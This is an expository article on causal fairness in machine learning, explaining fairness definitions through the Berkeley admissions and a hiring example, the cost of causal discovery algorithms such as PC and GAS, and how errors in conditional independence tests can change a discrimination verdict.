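# Causal fairness without a known causal graph

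## What causal fairness asks and why it needs a causal graph

Causal fairness is a family of definitions of discrimination in statistics and machine learning. Most other definitions of fairness compare rates, such as those of admission, hiring or wrong predictions, while causal definitions concern how a gap in rates came about. A sensitive attribute such as sex or race can influence a decision by several routes. Under the causal definitions, a decision is fair when the attribute has no influence through the routes that law or policy rules out. Applying these definitions requires knowing the routes, which are usually drawn as a causal graph, a diagram without cycles that has one node per attribute and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect.

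### The Berkeley admissions case

The graduate school of the University of California, Berkeley admitted 44.3% of its 8,442 male applicants and 34.6% of its 4,321 female applicants for autumn 1973. Fearing lawsuits and bad publicity, the university asked the statistician Peter Bickel to examine the figures (Sutherland, 2018, *What data does not tell us*). Bickel and two colleagues split the applicants by department, and most of the gap disappeared. Women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex.

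The effect appears in the six largest departments. Together they admitted about 44% of male applicants and 30% of female applicants, yet the largest department admitted 62% of its male applicants and 82% of its female applicants. *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, a teaching note that draws on the textbook by Freedman, Pisani and Purves, averages the departmental admission rates for each sex, weighting each department by its total number of applicants, men and women combined. The weighted averages are 39% for men and 43% for women.

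So a gap in rates does not necessarily mean discrimination, and equal rates do not rule it out. *Interventional Fairness* (Salimi, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) shows the second point with an invented college whose two departments choose applicants only by their hobbies, which are correlated with sex. One department admits 16 of 20 men and 16 of 80 women, and the other admits 16 of 80 men and 16 of 20 women. Overall, the college admits 32 of 100 men and 32 of 100 women.

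Splitting by department can also make a fair college look biased. Salimi and colleagues describe a second college, where both departments admit purely on qualifications and half of each sex qualifies. Fifty of 100 men and 50 of 100 women get in. One department admits all 10 of its men and 40 of its 50 women, and the other admits 40 of 90 men and 10 of 50 women. Within each department the college looks biased against women, but only because qualified women mostly applied to the first department and qualified men mostly to the second. The arithmetic is the same in both colleges, but the causal relationships between the attributes differ.

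### A small hiring graph

Take an employer filling a physically demanding job, a cut-down cousin of the case in Chikahara (2026), *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty*. The records hold five attributes:

- S, the applicant's sex, the sensitive attribute
- A, the score on a physical test
- I, the hobbies on the CV
- X, whether the applicant has taken a training course
- Y, the past hiring decision, which a model will learn to predict

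The arrows are S → A, S → I, X → A, A → Y, I → Y and X → Y. The employer counts the test score as admissible, meaning that sex is allowed to influence hiring through it, because the job needs strength. Hobbies are inadmissible. They can act as a proxy, an attribute that carries information about sex. Salimi and colleagues mention the captain of a women's chess team, in connection with a CV-scoring system that Amazon began in 2014. Amazon's team found that the system favoured men and edited it to ignore gender, but had no guarantee that other attributes would not act as proxies. The team dropped the project in 2017.

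Three shapes make up any such graph. S → A → Y is a chain, in which sex affects the score and the score affects the decision. A ← X → Y is a fork, in which the course improves both the score and the chance of a job, so the two would rise together even if the employer never looked at the score. In S → A ← X, A is a collider because two arrows point into it. Colliders behave the opposite way from chains and forks. Sex and training are unrelated among applicants at large but related among applicants with the same score. If men score higher on average, a woman who matches a man's score is more likely than he is to have taken the course.

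The general rule is d-separation. A set of attributes Z blocks a path if the path contains a chain or fork whose middle node is in Z, or a collider where neither the collider nor anything downstream of it is in Z. If Z blocks every path between two nodes, Z d-separates them. D-separation in the graph corresponds to conditional independence in the data, written S ⊥ Y | Z, which means that among people with the same values of Z, knowing a person's sex doesn't help predict the decision.

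In the hiring graph, {A, I, X} d-separates sex from the decision, but {A, I} does not, because holding the score fixed opens the path S → A ← X → Y. An auditor who compares men and women with equal scores and equal hobbies, but has no record of training, will find a sex gap even though no one at the firm used sex in the decision. The second college has the same problem, with qualifications in place of training.

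Berkeley may have it too. The statistician William Kruskal objected to Bickel's analysis on exactly this ground: something like state of residence might affect both the choice of department and the outcome. Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*, work out what the records can show once one allows for such a hidden common cause. If sex has no direct effect on admission, then the data must satisfy an inequality (here A stands for the department and Y for admission):

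max over a of Σ_y max over s of P(A = a, Y = y | S = s) ≤ 1

A violation of the inequality would establish a direct effect, given their other assumptions, but both fair and unfair models can meet it, so meeting it doesn't show whether admissions were fair. On the six largest departments, none of a million draws from their posterior distribution violated it, and they conclude that the fairness of the admissions is "undecidable". The bounds they reproduce for the direct effect within one department show how little the data constrain the answer. In the largest department, the effect of being a woman could be anywhere between −84 and +80 percentage points.

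The remaining tool separates seeing from doing. P(Y | A = a) describes people who happen to have score a. P(Y | do(A = a)), with Judea Pearl's do-operator, describes what would happen if an outside intervention gave everybody score a. On the graph, the intervention deletes every arrow into A and leaves the rest alone. An adjustment set is a set of attributes that lets one compute the second kind of quantity from data of the first kind. For an intervention on both sex and score in the hiring graph, X is enough:

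P(y | do(s), do(a)) = Σ_x P(y | s, a, x) P(x)

Simply conditioning on s and a would replace the weights P(x) with P(x | s, a), and the collider problem comes entirely from that difference. An intervention on sex alone needs no adjustment because no arrow points into S.

### Why several graphs fit the same data

Two assumptions connect graphs with data. Under the Markov assumption, every d-separation in the graph appears in the data as a conditional independence. Equivalently, the joint distribution splits into one factor per node given its direct causes:

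P(s, a, i, x, y) = P(s) P(x) P(a | s, x) P(i | s) P(y | a, i, x)

This is fairly safe if there are no hidden common causes, meaning that every common cause of two recorded attributes is also recorded. Faithfulness is the converse assumption that every independence in the data comes from the structure of the graph, and none from effects that cancel out. It can fail, as in a case Bhadane and colleagues construct where the admission decision is the exclusive-or of sex, department and a fair coin toss. Sex enters into every decision, but because the coin is fair, the decision is independent of sex within each department.

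Even with both assumptions in place, data rarely single out one graph. Suppose there are only three attributes, S, A and Y, and that S and Y are dependent but become independent given A. The chain S → A → Y, the reversed chain S ← A ← Y and the fork S ← A → Y all fit. The collider S → A ← Y does not, because it would make S and Y independent and, under faithfulness, dependent given A. The three graphs that fit form an equivalence class, the set of all graphs that imply the same conditional independences, so more data of the same kind cannot distinguish them.

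A CPDAG (completed partially directed acyclic graph) represents the whole class in one diagram. An edge is an arrow if it has the same direction in every graph in the class, and a plain line otherwise, so the three attributes above become S — A — Y. Background knowledge can turn lines into arrows. A test score does not cause a person's sex, which gives S → A. Then A → Y follows, because Y → A would create the collider that the data have excluded. The diagram with such knowledge added is an MPDAG (maximally oriented partially directed acyclic graph).

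In the hiring graph, colliders fix the direction of five of the six arrows, leaving only S — I open. That edge is important for fairness, but we can't tell from the records alone whether sex influences hobbies or hobbies influence sex. Common sense settles the direction here, but it would be less help with neighbourhood and income, for example.

### Four definitions and what each takes from the graph

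From here on, we judge the fairness of Ŷ, the prediction of a model that uses some or all of A, I and X. Each input the model uses has an arrow into Ŷ. V denotes all recorded features other than sex.

The strictest of the well-known definitions comes from Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*. A prediction is counterfactually fair if it would be the same had the person's sensitive attribute been different. With Ŷ(s′) for the prediction the same person would have received under S = s′, the condition is

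P(Ŷ(s) = y | S = s, V = v) = P(Ŷ(s′) = y | S = s, V = v)

for every y, every v and every pair of values s and s′. Computing the right-hand side takes three steps. Suppose the test score equals 50, plus 10 for men, plus 5 for the course, plus a personal remainder. A woman who took the course scored 62. First, infer what is peculiar to her: the remainder is 7. Second, set her sex to male. Third, recompute everything downstream, which gives a score of 72. A model that hires at 65 and above rejects her and would have accepted her as a man, so it fails.

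The graph shows which attributes are descendants of S, meaning those one can reach from S by following arrows. Kusner and colleagues prove that any prediction built only from non-descendants is counterfactually fair. In the hiring graph, the score and the hobbies are descendants, so the training course is the only attribute left. The personal remainders are also non-descendants and are much more informative, but extracting them requires the equations behind the arrows as well as the arrows.

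"Counterfactual Fairness" tests its approach by predicting first-year grades from a survey of 21,790 law students, and its fair predictors were less accurate than the unfair ones. In the paper's causal model, race and sex influence every recorded score, so the weakest assumptions leave no usable feature. A fair predictor based on a postulated hidden "knowledge" variable had a root mean square error of 0.929, and one based on the residuals from a full additive model had an error of 0.918. A model with every feature, including race and sex, had an error of 0.873. Leaving out only race and sex gave 0.894, but that model was still unfair by the paper's definition.

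An employer who needs strong workers will object that the physical test ought to count. Path-specific fairness makes room for this. In the version of Chiappa (2018), *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, a decision is fair if it would have been the same had the sensitive attribute differed along the unfair pathways only. Call the set of unfair paths Π, and let Ŷ(s′ via Π) be the prediction when the change to s′ travels along those paths while every other path still carries s:

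P(Ŷ(s′ via Π) = y | S = s, V = v) = P(Ŷ(s) = y | S = s, V = v)

When S → I → Ŷ is the unfair path, one changes the applicant's sex, lets her hobbies change in response, holds her test score fixed, and checks that the prediction stays the same. If Π contains every path from S to Ŷ, the definition becomes counterfactual fairness, as *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) shows. The graph must include every directed path from S to Ŷ, and people must then sort those paths into fair and unfair. If the graph is missing an arrow, nobody will block the paths that run through it.

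On the Berkeley data, the corresponding quantity is the direct effect of sex, with the path through department counted as fair. Without hidden common causes, the effect of a switch from s to s′ is

Σ_a [P(Y = 1 | S = s′, A = a) − P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a)] P(A = a | S = s)

Here s is woman and s′ is man. In the six largest departments, 30.3% of women were admitted. Applying each department's admission rate for men to the women who applied there also gives 30.3%, so the effect is close to zero. Bhadane and colleagues warn that a sum like this can be zero because some departments favour women and others favour men. That seems to be part of the explanation here, since the largest department's admission rate was 20 points higher for women and two other departments' rates were a few points higher for men.

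Interventional fairness gives up on the individual and compares distributions. Set the admissible attributes to some value, set the sensitive attribute first to one value and then to another, and the distribution of predictions must not change:

P(Ŷ = y | do(S = s), do(A = a)) = P(Ŷ = y | do(S = s′), do(A = a))

for all y, a, s and s′. In the hiring case everyone gets the same test score, everyone becomes a woman and then a man, hobbies respond, and the hiring rate has to be equal in the two worlds. Fixing A is what gives the test its teeth. Salimi and colleagues imagine one department that admits only qualified men and another that admits only qualified women, where applicants of both sexes spread evenly and half of them qualify. A quarter of each sex gets in, so an intervention on sex alone has no effect on the overall rate. Fix the department and the rates are a half against zero.

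The graph determines the adjustment set, which here is X. An analyst can then estimate the effect in the definition using the earlier sum for do(s) and do(a), with Ŷ in place of Y. With the wrong graph, the analyst can adjust for the wrong attributes and certify a model as fair based on a number that is not the causal effect.

Justifiable fairness, also from Salimi and colleagues, repeats the same requirement for every set K of attributes that contains A:

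P(Ŷ = y | do(S = s), do(K = k)) = P(Ŷ = y | do(S = s′), do(K = k)) for every K ⊇ A

The extra sets catch cancellation. Suppose the model rewards typically male hobbies among applicants who took the course and typically female hobbies among those who did not. With only the score fixed, the two tendencies can offset each other; once the course is fixed too, the gap appears. On the graph the check is simple. If every directed path from S to Ŷ passes through an admissible attribute, the model is justifiably fair, and under faithfulness the converse holds as well. A model that uses hobbies fails because of S → I → Ŷ, while one that uses only the score and the course passes. (Salimi and colleagues also derive a sufficient condition that needs no graph, only a conditional independence in the training data.)

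In the 2019 paper, "interventional fairness" means the stricter requirement that equality hold for every set K, with no attribute counted as admissible. Later papers, including Chikahara's, use the term for the looser version that holds only A fixed, and this has become the common usage.

Researchers disagree about whether a group-level definition of fairness is good enough. Kusner and colleagues object that decisions can be equal on average while strongly discriminating against half the population and favouring the other half just as strongly. Salimi and colleagues concede that their definition does not guarantee fairness to individuals, but argue that nobody can estimate individual counterfactuals from data, whereas interventional distributions are at least testable. Both points seem right, and the choice depends on how much one is willing to assume about the equations relating the variables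 in the causal graph.

### Why methods assumed a graph, and why few organisations have one

All four definitions are statements about a causal model, so the early papers started from one. Kusner and colleagues require the user to supply the model for their algorithm. They say that its equations are in general impossible to falsify, even with experimental data, because infinitely many sets of equations fit the same distribution, and that the model should be treated as a provisional conjecture. They see this as a reason to state the assumptions explicitly, since a looser criterion that relies on there being no cancellation still makes a counterfactual claim, only implicitly. A verdict of "fair" holds only relative to the true model, as *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness* (2022) explains, and the analyst has to hope that the fitted model is close to it.

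The full causal graph is unlikely to be known outside textbook examples. Salimi and colleagues call the assumption of a known causal model unrealistic in practice. Zuo, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph*, attribute the difficulty to insufficient understanding of the system. A personnel file with 20 attributes contains 190 pairs, and for each pair somebody must decide whether there is an arrow and which way it points. They must also establish that nothing outside the file affects two attributes inside it. Few human resources departments employ anyone who could do this, and two experts who tried would probably disagree.

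It is also unclear what a node for race or sex should represent. A 2023 blog post, *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML lies a ridiculously hard social science problem*, argues that race cannot be switched while a person's other attributes stay fixed, and that treating it this way reduces race to skin colour and ignores how society constructs it. A similar problem arises in the Berkeley graph. Ticking "male" on a form does not make anyone like engineering, so if the arrow from sex to department means anything, S must stand for a whole upbringing. Kusner and colleagues answer that an intervention on race or sex is shorthand for a bundle of narrower interventions, some of them feasible, such as randomising the names on job applications. Race can then still be treated as a cause, but the modeller must decide which parts of the bundle belong in S and which need their own nodes,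 and the set of paths to block depends on that decision.

An organisation without a causal graph can try to learn one from its records, a process called causal discovery. This can require a very large number of statistical tests when there are many attributes. Zuo and colleagues point out that without strong assumptions about how the data arose, such as linear effects or additive noise, the search generally ends with an equivalence class of graphs, which leaves the direction of some arrows undecided.

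## How many tests and how much time causal discovery takes

The best-known algorithm for causal discovery is PC, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, who published it in 1991. It spends most of its running time on CI tests, which are statistical tests of whether a conditional independence holds in a sample. The number of tests depends on the number of attributes, but even more on how densely they are connected.

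### The PC algorithm step by step

The hiring records from earlier contain sex S, test score A, hobbies I, training course X and hiring decision Y. Suppose faithfulness holds, there are no hidden common causes and every test gives the right answer. PC first draws a line between every pair of attributes, ten in all, and then deletes lines in rounds.

- **Nothing held fixed.** PC tests all ten pairs. Sex is independent of the training course, and so are hobbies, so S — X and I — X go.
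- **One attribute held fixed.** Scores and hobbies are related only because sex influences both. They are independent given S, so A — I goes.
- **Two attributes held fixed.** No pair becomes independent, and all seven remaining lines stay.
- **Three attributes held fixed.** Sex and the decision are independent given {A, I, X}, so S — Y goes.

The six remaining lines are the six edges of the true graph. For each deleted line, PC also stores the set of attributes that made the pair independent.

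PC tries only some of the possible sets. If there is no arrow between two attributes, the direct causes of one of them are always enough to separate the pair, and those causes are among its neighbours. So when PC tests a pair, it holds fixed only attributes that still have a line to one of the two, and each deletion leaves fewer tests for later rounds. In the hiring graph, PC runs about 50 of the 80 possible tests. In the original version, the order in which PC visits the pairs can affect which lines it deletes, as the survey *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) explains. Newer variants remove this dependence.

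The next stage finds the colliders. In S — A — X, S and X have no line between them, and PC separated them without holding A fixed. It couldn't have done so if A were the middle of a chain or a fork, so A must be a collider and the arrows are S → A ← X. The same reasoning gives I → Y ← X and A → Y ← I. S is not a collider between A and I, because PC had to hold S fixed to separate A from I.

Finally, PC applies some rules due to Christopher Meek, which direct any line that can only point one way:

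- If u → v — w, and u and w have no line between them, then v → w. The reverse arrow would create a collider that the previous stage would have found.
- If u → v → w and u — w, then u → w. The reverse arrow would create a cycle.
- If u — v, and u also has lines to two unconnected nodes that both have arrows into v, then u → v. The reverse arrow would force either a cycle or a new collider.

A fourth rule matters only when somebody adds background knowledge. None of the rules applies to S — I in the hiring graph, so that line stays undirected. The collider stage and Meek's rules reuse results that PC already has and take almost no time, so most of the running time goes to deleting lines.

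### What the exponent depends on

Suppose that we test every pair of attributes given every set of up to three others. With p attributes, the number of tests is

C(p, 2) × [1 + C(p − 2, 1) + C(p − 2, 2) + C(p − 2, 3)]

where C(p, 2) is the number of pairs. For 30 attributes this is 435 × (1 + 28 + 378 + 3,276), or about 1.6 million. For 100 attributes it is 4,950 × (1 + 98 + 4,753 + 152,096), or about 777 million. These are upper bounds, since PC would skip most of the sets. At a thousand tests a second, the first number would take 27 minutes and the second nine days.

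This growth is roughly the fifth power of p, but it becomes exponential when the size of the conditioning sets is not limited. There are then C(p, 2) × 2^(p−2) possible tests, which is 117 billion for 30 attributes and about 1.6 × 10^33 for 100. Running that many tests could reduce the reliance on faithfulness. *Causal Discovery with False Positive Error Control* (2026) presents a cautious variant of PC with a setting for how many violations of faithfulness it can handle. At the highest setting, the variant's guarantee against errors does not require faithfulness, but it performs every possible test.

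In ordinary PC, the graph limits the size of the conditioning sets. If d is the largest number of neighbours that any attribute has, PC needs p^O(d) tests, meaning p raised to some constant multiple of d. Following earlier work by Claassen and colleagues, *Local Markov Equivalence for PC-style Local Causal Discovery* (2025) gives a more precise figure of order p^(d+2) when d stays fixed. So if each attribute has at most four neighbours however many attributes we record, the number of tests is polynomial in p, the number of attributes.

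The other extreme is a clique, a group of attributes with a line between every two of them. No test can delete any of these lines, so PC keeps testing with larger and larger conditioning sets. *Local Causal Discovery for Estimating Causal Effects* (2023) shows that PC needs on the order of 2^N tests for a clique of N attributes.

Very sparse graphs need few tests. If the graph is a tree or a collection of trees, each test has to hold at most one attribute fixed, and *Optimal structure learning and conditional independence testing* (2025) describes a version of PC that uses only on the order of p³ tests. That is 12,615 tests for 30 attributes and 490,050 for 100. However, someone has to know in advance that the graph is a tree, and the hiring graph is not one.

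Software libraries also let the user cap the size of the conditioning sets. A cap keeps the number of tests polynomial in the number of variables for any graph, but some false lines may remain. In the hiring graph, a cap of two would leave the line between sex and the decision, which an auditor could mistake for direct discrimination.

### A better algorithm, and a limit on all of them

PC finds all the lines first and then works out their directions. *On the Number of Conditional Independence Tests in Constraint-based Causal Discovery* (Franquesa Monés, Zhang and Uhler, 2026) shows that doing both at once can take far fewer tests. If we already knew an order in which causes come before their effects, one test per pair of attributes would be enough, or 435 tests for 30 attributes. For each pair, we would hold fixed every other attribute that comes before the later one and check whether the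 two were still dependent. The difficult part is finding the order, and the paper's algorithm, Greedy Ancestral Search (GAS), uses its tests to do that.

GAS builds up a set of attributes that always contains all of its own causes. In each round, it sets aside attributes that must come later, and adds the rest to the set. Two patterns in the test results identify the later ones:

- Two attributes are independent, but become dependent once w is also held fixed. Then w is a collider or lies downstream of one.
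- An attribute in the set and an attribute w outside it are dependent, but become independent given some further attributes outside the set. Then w has a cause that is not yet in the set.

In the hiring graph, sex and training are independent, but they become dependent given either the score or the decision. The first round therefore sets aside the score and the decision, and adds sex, hobbies and training. In the second round, score and hobbies are independent given sex and training, but become dependent when the decision is also given. So this round adds only the score, and the decision comes last. Lines between attributes from different rounds point from the earlier to the later, which gives the same five arrows as PC. S — I stays undirected because both attributes were added in the first round.

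GAS still has to search for sets that separate pairs, but the sizes of those sets are limited by the CPDAG, the diagram that represents the equivalence class. If s is the number of attributes in the CPDAG's largest undirected clique (a clique whose lines all lack arrowheads), GAS never needs to hold fixed more than s attributes outside the growing set. This follows from a theorem G. A. Dirac proved in 1961, that any minimal set separating two nodes is a clique in the kind of undirected graph that remains once the colliders are set aside. GAS therefore needs p^O(s) tests.

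The size s cannot exceed d + 1 and is often much smaller. In the hiring graph, d is 3 and s is 2. Franquesa Monés and colleagues draw a family of graphs where one attribute has p − 2 neighbours, which makes PC's bound exponential in p, while s remains 2.

They then prove that no algorithm based on CI tests can do much better. Any such algorithm needs at least 2^s − s − 1 tests to be sure that it has the right equivalence class. The proof goes roughly as follows:

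1. Take the largest undirected clique, with s attributes. It has 2^s subsets, of which s leave out exactly one attribute and one leaves out none. That leaves 2^s − s − 1 subsets that leave out at least two.
2. Each test holds some set of attributes fixed, and that set overlaps the clique in exactly one subset. With fewer than 2^s − s − 1 tests, there must be a subset W, leaving out at least two attributes, that was never the overlap.
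3. Since none of the lines in the clique has a fixed direction, its attributes can come in any causal order. Choose one that starts with an attribute u, continues with the attributes in W, and then has an attribute v.
4. Delete the arrow u → v. The graphs with and without this arrow disagree only about tests whose overlap with the clique is exactly W, and nobody has run such a test.

So both graphs fit all the results, even though they belong to different equivalence classes. The minimum is 1,013 tests with s = 10 and about a million with s = 20. If there is an arrow between every two of 30 attributes, then s = 30 and the minimum exceeds a billion. Even after all those tests, the CPDAG would have no arrows, because we can't infer the direction of any edge from a graph without independences.

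This limit applies to data collected without intervening in the system. The method in *Statistical Inference for Causal Discovery under Selection and Latent Variables* (Hou, Park and Li, 2026) needs at most 2.5p² tests for p attributes, or 2,250 for 30, when each attribute has its own experiment, even if there are hidden common causes. The paper's data come from cells in which biologists can perturb one gene at a time, but an employer can't experimentally change applicants' sex or schooling.

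Another way to save tests is to remove attributes one at a time. Akbari, Ghassami and colleagues (2021), in *Recursive Causal Structure Learning in the Presence of Latent Variables*, look for an attribute that they can remove without changing the relations among the rest. They find its neighbours, remove it, and repeat with the remaining attributes. Their method needs on the order of p² + pk²2^k tests in the worst case. If there are no hidden common causes and no selection in the sample, k is the largest number of direct causes of any attribute. They also prove that any method based on CI tests needs at least on the order of p² + pk2^k tests in the worst case, so no such method can need far fewer than theirs. Unlike PC's bound, theirs doesn't grow with the number of effects an attribute has. This could be useful for fairness, because sex and race plausibly affect many attributes but have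 few recorded causes.

### How the algorithms compare in practice

Franquesa Monés and colleagues compare GAS and PC on only one real-world dataset, Airfoil, which has six variables from NASA measurements of the noise made by wing sections. Out of 240 possible tests, GAS ran 46 distinct ones and PC ran 104. A variant called GAS+, which adds extra tests at the end, ran 50. But only PC's output correctly showed that the angle of attack, which the experimenters set, has no causes among the other variables.

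Another of their datasets simulates the activity of 100 genes in 2,700 cells, and they found PC computationally infeasible on it. The underlying network has only 258 arrows, so a gene has about five neighbours on average, but one hub gene regulates 76 others. To check a line between the hub and one of its targets, PC might have to go through about 4 × 10^22 subsets of the hub's 75 other neighbours. A single hub is therefore enough to make PC too slow, even when the graph as a whole is sparse. GAS and GAS+ both finished, and GAS+ recovered the network more accurately than the rival algorithm that could also run. Akbari and colleagues' bound also suggests that the hub shouldn't be a fundamental obstacle, because only ten genes regulate anything and so no gene can have more than ten direct causes.

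On random networks of 40 nodes, all the algorithms are fast. The table gives averages over three runs. The error is the structural Hamming distance, which counts the edges one would have to add, delete or redirect to get the true graph.

| Average neighbours | PC time (s) | GAS time (s) | PC error | GAS error | GAS+ error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.6 | 1.76 | 0.04 | 105 | 381 | 283 |
| 14.3 | 1.48 | 0.01 | 225 | 426 | 290 |
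| 17.1 | 3.32 | 0.01 | 305 | 450 | 295 |

PC is at least 40 times slower than GAS, but on a 40-attribute dataset it takes only two seconds and makes far fewer errors, so it is almost certainly the better choice there. The case for GAS is stronger when the graph is dense or has a large hub.

PC finishes more quickly on dense networks than the theory would lead one to expect, I think mostly because its tests make mistakes. Each edge it wrongly deletes in an early round leaves fewer conditioning sets to try later. In another experiment, on 50 nodes with about 45 neighbours each, PC found only 9% of the true edges. So a short running time on real records isn't evidence that the graph is sparse.

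### Methods that score graphs, and what NP-hardness means

Other methods search for the graph that best fits the data as a whole. Greedy equivalence search (GES) gives each equivalence class a score that rewards fit and penalises complexity. It starts with no edges, adds whichever edge improves the score most until no addition improves it, and then removes edges in the same way. The score is a sum of one term per attribute, so each step recomputes only a few terms.

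According to *Score-based Greedy Search for Structure Identification of Partially Observed Linear Causal Models* (2025), GES and PC are both exponential in the number of variables at worst and polynomial when the graph is sparse. That paper's method, which also looks for hidden variables, takes about a minute on average for a graph of 20 variables. Running time also depends on the software. In *A Comparison of Public Causal Search Packages on Linear, Gaussian Data* (2017), one package took 0.67 seconds to run GES and another took 0.08 seconds.

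Max-min hill climbing (MMHC) is a hybrid method. It uses CI tests to list possible neighbours for each attribute, then searches for a high-scoring graph that uses only edges between listed neighbours. This can save a lot of time if the lists are short.

Stronger assumptions can make the exponential search unnecessary. LiNGAM assumes that all effects are linear and that the noise is not Gaussian. It repeatedly picks the attribute that looks least like an effect of the others and subtracts its influence from the rest. By my count, this takes about 9,000 pairwise regressions for 30 attributes, and it returns a single graph instead of an equivalence class. But Binkytė, Makhlouf and colleagues (2023) could not apply LiNGAM to either of the two main fairness datasets in *Causal Discovery for Fairness*, because both datasets mix numbers with categories.

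Continuous optimisation replaces the search through separate graphs with a search over a matrix W of edge weights. The best-known example is NOTEARS, from 2018, which requires that

tr(exp(W ∘ W)) − p = 0

where ∘ multiplies the matrices entry by entry. This equation holds exactly when the graph has no cycles, so standard numerical methods can adjust all the weights together. Each evaluation takes time of order p³. However, the search can get stuck at a solution that is only the best in its neighbourhood, so avoiding the exponential search means giving up the guarantee of finding the best graph.

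Pretrained models are a more recent option. *Sample, estimate, aggregate* (2024) runs a classical algorithm on small groups of variables and trains a neural network to combine the results. Most of the computation is therefore in training, which happens once. But the classical algorithm still has to run on every new dataset, and the method uses simple tests partly because they are faster than kernel-based ones, which can detect a wider range of dependences.

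Chickering proved in 1996 that learning the best-scoring graph is NP-complete, and in 2004 he, Heckerman and Meek proved that the problem remains NP-hard with large samples. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can solve every case in time polynomial in the number of attributes. These results don't show how long a particular dataset with 13 attributes will take, though people often cite them to explain why discovery is slow. They also don't rule out fast methods that usually find a good graph without guaranteeing the best one.

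The NP-hardness result also doesn't carry over to learning sparse graphs from conditional independence (CI) tests. As Franquesa Monés and colleagues point out, Claassen and colleagues showed in 2013 that this problem is not NP-hard if the number of neighbours is bounded. Learning graphs with large undirected cliques is in one sense harder than NP-hardness suggests, because even checking a proposed answer takes exponentially many tests, whether or not P = NP.

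### Is discovery too expensive for fairness datasets?

Papers on fairness often give the computation required as a reason to avoid learning the graph. Zheng, Jiang and Tan (2025), in *CausalPre*, write that the complexity of MMHC grows exponentially with the number of attributes. They limit one of their experiments to six attributes so that recovering the graph stays feasible. Zhang, Wu and Wu (2016), in *A Causal Framework for Discovering and Removing Direct and Indirect Discrimination*, say that the complexity of PC is exponential in the number of attributes and the number of values each can take.

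As a statement about the worst case, the claim about the number of attributes is correct, since in a dense graph d grows along with p. But it matters how large p actually is. Zheng and colleagues use three standard datasets: COMPAS, about criminal defendants in Florida; Adult, about the incomes of Americans; and Census-KDD, a larger census file. The number of tests follows from the formulas above:

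| Dataset | Attributes | Tests with up to three held fixed | All possible tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 8 | 1,176 | 1,792 |
| Adult | 13 | 18,096 | 159,744 |
| Census-KDD | 28 | 1.1 million | 25 billion |

At a thousand tests a second, running every possible test would take two seconds on COMPAS and less than three minutes on Adult, so the exponential worst case is not a problem for these two datasets. It could be a problem for Census-KDD, where all possible tests would take 294 days. Tests with up to three attributes held fixed would take only 19 minutes, so whether running time is a problem for Census-KDD depends on how dense the graph is.

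The point about the number of values seems to me to conflate how many tests are needed with how reliable each test is. A given graph requires the same number of tests however many values its attributes have, but each test becomes less reliable as the number of values grows. Attributes in Adult have 13 values on average, so holding three of them fixed splits the 32,561 records into about 2,200 groups of around 15 people. Within each group, the test has to compare two attributes that may have 13 values each. Zhang and colleagues reduced every attribute in Adult to two values, which improves reliability as well as speed but discards information.

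In practice, researchers run full discovery on these datasets without much trouble. Zhang and colleagues ran PC on 11 attributes of Adult and 12 of the Dutch census. Binkytė and colleagues ran PC, GES and FCI (an extension of PC that allows for hidden common causes) on five attributes of COMPAS and seven of Adult. Two 2026 papers, *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices* and *Causal Humility*, also run several discovery algorithms on Adult. In *Causal Humility*, PC, FCI and GES returned substantially different graphs.

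*Local Causal Discovery for Structural Evidence of Direct Discrimination*, by Maasch, Gan and colleagues, reports the largest differences in running time. Its method looks only for the direct causes of the outcome. On data about reoffending and liver transplants, the methods it was compared with ran 11 to 1,021 times as many tests and took 46 to 5,870 times as long. But these are ratios, so the slower methods may still be fast enough in practice. If the fast method takes a tenth of a second, one that takes 5,870 times as long finishes in under ten minutes, which would be no obstacle for an organisation that audits its hiring once a year.

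Most organisations can also reduce the number of tests by using knowledge they already have. Both Zhang and colleagues and Binkytė and colleagues sort the attributes into three tiers by time. In Adult, for example, sex and age come first, then education and marital status, then working hours and income. No arrow may point from a later tier to an earlier one. The tiers give only a partial causal order. With a complete order, the 28 attributes of Census-KDD would need only 378 tests, but many of those tests would hold more than 20 attributes fixed at once, which is hard to do reliably with categorical records.

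## How errors in a learned graph change the fairness verdict

PC recovered the hiring graph only because we assumed every CI test gives the correct result. Tests on real records are sometimes wrong, and one wrong result can determine whether an audit finds discrimination.

### How a CI test works

Suppose a lender has records of 1,000 loan applicants. S is whether the applicant is disabled, X is income, and Y is whether the lender approved the loan.

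| | Disabled applicants approved | Other applicants approved |
|---|---|---|
| Low income | 60 of 150 (40%) | 60 of 200 (30%) |
| High income | 40 of 50 (80%) | 420 of 600 (70%) |
| All | 100 of 200 (50%) | 480 of 800 (60%) |

To test S ⊥ Y | X, an analyst splits the applicants by income and compares the counts in each group with the counts we would expect under independence. Of the 350 low-income applicants, 120 got a loan. If disability made no difference among them, about 51 of the 150 disabled applicants would have got one, but 60 did. The G-test, a standard test for categorical data, adds up such discrepancies over all the groups:

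G² = 2 Σ O × ln(O / E)

Here O is the number of people in a cell of the table (such as disabled, low income, approved) and E is the expected number. G² is about 6.2 for the lender's records. If approval were independent of disability given income, a value at least this high would occur by chance about 4.6% of the time.

PC keeps a line if that probability is below a threshold the user picks. With a threshold of 5%, PC keeps the line between disability and approval, and with 1% it removes it. Binkytė and colleagues used the default of 1% in their experiments, although they mention that 5% is recommended for categorical data. A lender with 1,000 records could therefore get either answer about direct discrimination, depending on a setting that few people would think to check. PC also treats a failure to detect dependence as evidence of independence, which is a mistake in a small sample.

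As with the Adult data, each further attribute held fixed leaves fewer people in each group. If the lender also holds fixed the applicant's region, which has ten values and is unrelated to the other attributes, the applicants fall into 20 groups instead of two. By a rough calculation, the chance of detecting an effect of this size at the 5% threshold drops from about 60% to about 24%. Three ten-valued attributes would make 1,000 groups with one applicant each on average, and a group of one allows no comparison. A full table of 20 attributes with ten values each has 10^20 cells, which is more than ten billion for every person alive.

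PC tests small conditioning sets first, so it often avoids the worst of this. But Binkytė and colleagues warn that samples need to be especially large when several categorical attributes cause the same attribute. In fairness data, that attribute is usually the decision.

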